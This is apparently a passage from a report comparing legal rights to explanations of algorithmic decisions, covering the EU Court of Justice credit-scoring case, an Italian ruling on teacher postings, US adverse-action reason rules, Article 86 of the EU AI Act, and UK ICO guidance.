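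A company could hand over a formula that it doesn't use, so the expert's list of other scores was a sensible addition. If the formula reproduces a year's worth of scores, it is probably the one the company uses. But running that check also requires the data behind those scores, which belong to other people whom the GDPR also protects.

The Court dealt with parts of this problem. Under a different part of the same article, CK can check that her personal data are correct. She can also demand the profile that the phone operator received, and the bureau must explain why that profile differed from the score it told her about. These rights would have exposed the contradiction in her case, because the conflict is obvious to anyone who sees both results.

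But the Vienna court had asked more broadly whether the information must allow a person to determine if the decision was really based on it. The Court repeated that the explanation must give the procedure actually applied, but provided no general way for the person to verify this. A false explanation is therefore unlawful, but the person who receives it may never find out that it is false.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

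A data protection authority or court can see information that the affected person may not. Under the GDPR, the authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The Court also held that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A court may disclose all or part of the information, but no more than the person needs for an effective legal remedy.

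Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because a member state can't decide in advance how the right of access weighs against trade secrets. The weighing also can't leave the person with no information.

The bureau doesn't have to give CK the complete algorithm as its explanation, but a judge can still demand it. The machine-translated title of CDBF's commentary can give the mistaken impression that the Court banned disclosure of the algorithm.

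This is a reasonable division of labour. The applicant gets an account they can read, and an authority or a court-appointed expert can check it against the formal model. Its weakness is that someone has to start the process and keep it going. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's answer. The dispute was over a contract worth 120 euros a year.

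In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is sceptical of both counterfactual explanations and full transparency when governments use algorithms. People have to take a counterfactual on authority, because it doesn't show them the reasons for the decision or how reliable the procedure is. Existing methods also produce only a few of the many possible counterfactuals, so whoever designs the method influences what people do next. Pamuk imagines an agency that tells parents what they must change to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Full transparency, meanwhile, gives power mainly to experts, many of them from private companies.

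Pamuk would have governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards that people have settled politically. That would better explain why an address should count. But checking whether a lender had made a mistake in one person's case would still require the formula or someone with access to it.

### Italy's misplaced teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, had already asked for both the formula and a plain account of it in ruling no. 2270 (2019). The case was an appeal by secondary school teachers whom the education ministry had hired under a national recruitment plan in 2015. An algorithm had assigned them to distant provinces, to teach subjects and age groups they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted in their home provinces.

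The Consiglio di Stato encouraged automation for large, standardised procedures that leave no room for discretion, partly because automation rules out negligence or bad faith by an official. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, which must meet the same standards of transparency and reasonableness as any other administrative rule. People must therefore be able to learn who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it applies. The "technical formula" must also come with explanations that translate it into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.

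That translation is close to what Leslie means by a semantic explanation, because it explains what the steps are for. It was possible here because parliament had written the rule before anyone wrote the program. The law required the ministry to consider provinces in each teacher's order of preference and, within each province, types of post in the same way. Anyone who knew how the algorithm worked could have compared it with that rule. The results seemed to contradict the rule, but the court held that it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, and that this alone was enough to invalidate the procedure.

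A trained credit model is harder to translate, because it gets its rule from data and there may be no earlier text to compare it with. The Consiglio di Stato mentions deep learning only in passing, when it calls for constant testing and updating.

The two courts also faced different defendants. The Austrian bureau was a private company that claimed a trade secret. The Italian ministry was exercising public power, and the ruling in its case doesn't discuss trade secrets. Later Italian judges have continued to apply the strict standard to public bodies. Chambers and Partners' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania Naples, Sec. III* describes a 2022 case in which a public agency had used an algorithm to recalculate a farmer's mountain allowance and wanted some of the money back. The court held that the agency had to make the algorithm knowable and comprehensible.

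### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), these must be specific, be the principal reasons, and accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

"Principal" and "scored" can refer to different facts. A letter that named the refused applicant's earlier default would mention a factor that the lender had actually scored, but the applicant would wrongly conclude that the default had affected the decision.

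As quoted by CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry, the official commentary on Regulation B also requires a lender to give the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. An American lender that refused someone over a recent move would have to name the move, but this passage doesn't require it to explain the connection.

The CFPB tried to clarify these duties for complex algorithms. In its 2022 circular, as summarized on JD Supra, it warned that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The 2023 circular, quoted in Venable (2023), added an example. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, the lender probably can't just write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes the profession mattered for that reason. That phrase is the lender's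 guess about the profession's role in the model, and the CFPB wanted the lender to name the input itself.

Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds with Existing Law* (2023) objected that the second circular set a higher standard for inputs with no intuitive link to a person's finances. According to Covington, this contradicted the official commentary and also the first circular, which had treated complex and conventional methods alike.

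The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, because a circular only interprets them. The official commentary isn't on the list. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons, but the CFPB no longer explains what this means for a complex model.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has since created a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's "role" in the process that led to a decision and of the "main elements" of the decision. The organisation that used the system to make the decision has to provide them.

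The right covers most of the uses that the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk, including judging a person's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's right, this right doesn't require a computer to make the decision alone, so it can also cover a bank clerk's decision based on a score. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

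"Role" here means the role of the whole system in the bank's procedure. A bank could perhaps explain that role by saying that the clerk looked at the score first and then at the applicant's payslips, without knowing what the parts inside the model do. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" might require more, and CDBF suggests that the ruling in CK's case could help to interpret Article 86.

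Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable in July, kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides about the original proposal, the European Commission acknowledged that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The final version has the same structure, so in December 2026 a refused applicant formally has the right but can't yet use it.

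Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On that wording, a bank that keeps its old credit model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would still apply to decisions the model makes on its own.

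### Britain's "rationale explanation"

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is the official text closest to Leslie's distinction. The British government requested it in April 2018 from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute. The guidance dates from May 2020 and describes six types of explanation. One of them, the rationale explanation, gives the reasons that led to a decision in accessible, non-technical terms. The others cover matters such as who is responsible and whether the decision was fair.

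To give a rationale explanation, an organisation first works out how the model's components contributed to the output, then explains this in everyday language. It might tell the refused applicant that the lender's model normally counts a steady income in a person's favour, but not when the person has a debt. This goes further than the counterfactual that the Court of Justice would accept, because it also describes how the debt led to the refusal. For models that nobody can read directly, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* recommends additional tools to produce an account of how they work. Such an account can be wrong, so a rationale explanation needs checking as much as the lender's letter does, even if it reads well.

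The guidance has never been binding. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* presents it as good practice and says it isn't a statutory code. By December 2025 the ICO was reviewing it because of a new data protection law, though it was still on the ICO's website in July 2026. That law has also made automated decisions easier to justify. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new system has been in effect since 5 February 2026.

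The ICO consulted on new draft guidance that spring. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO tells organisations in the draft to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", much as the Court of Justice did in paragraph 59. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) reports that regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In June the ICO listed the code among its work for 2026/27.
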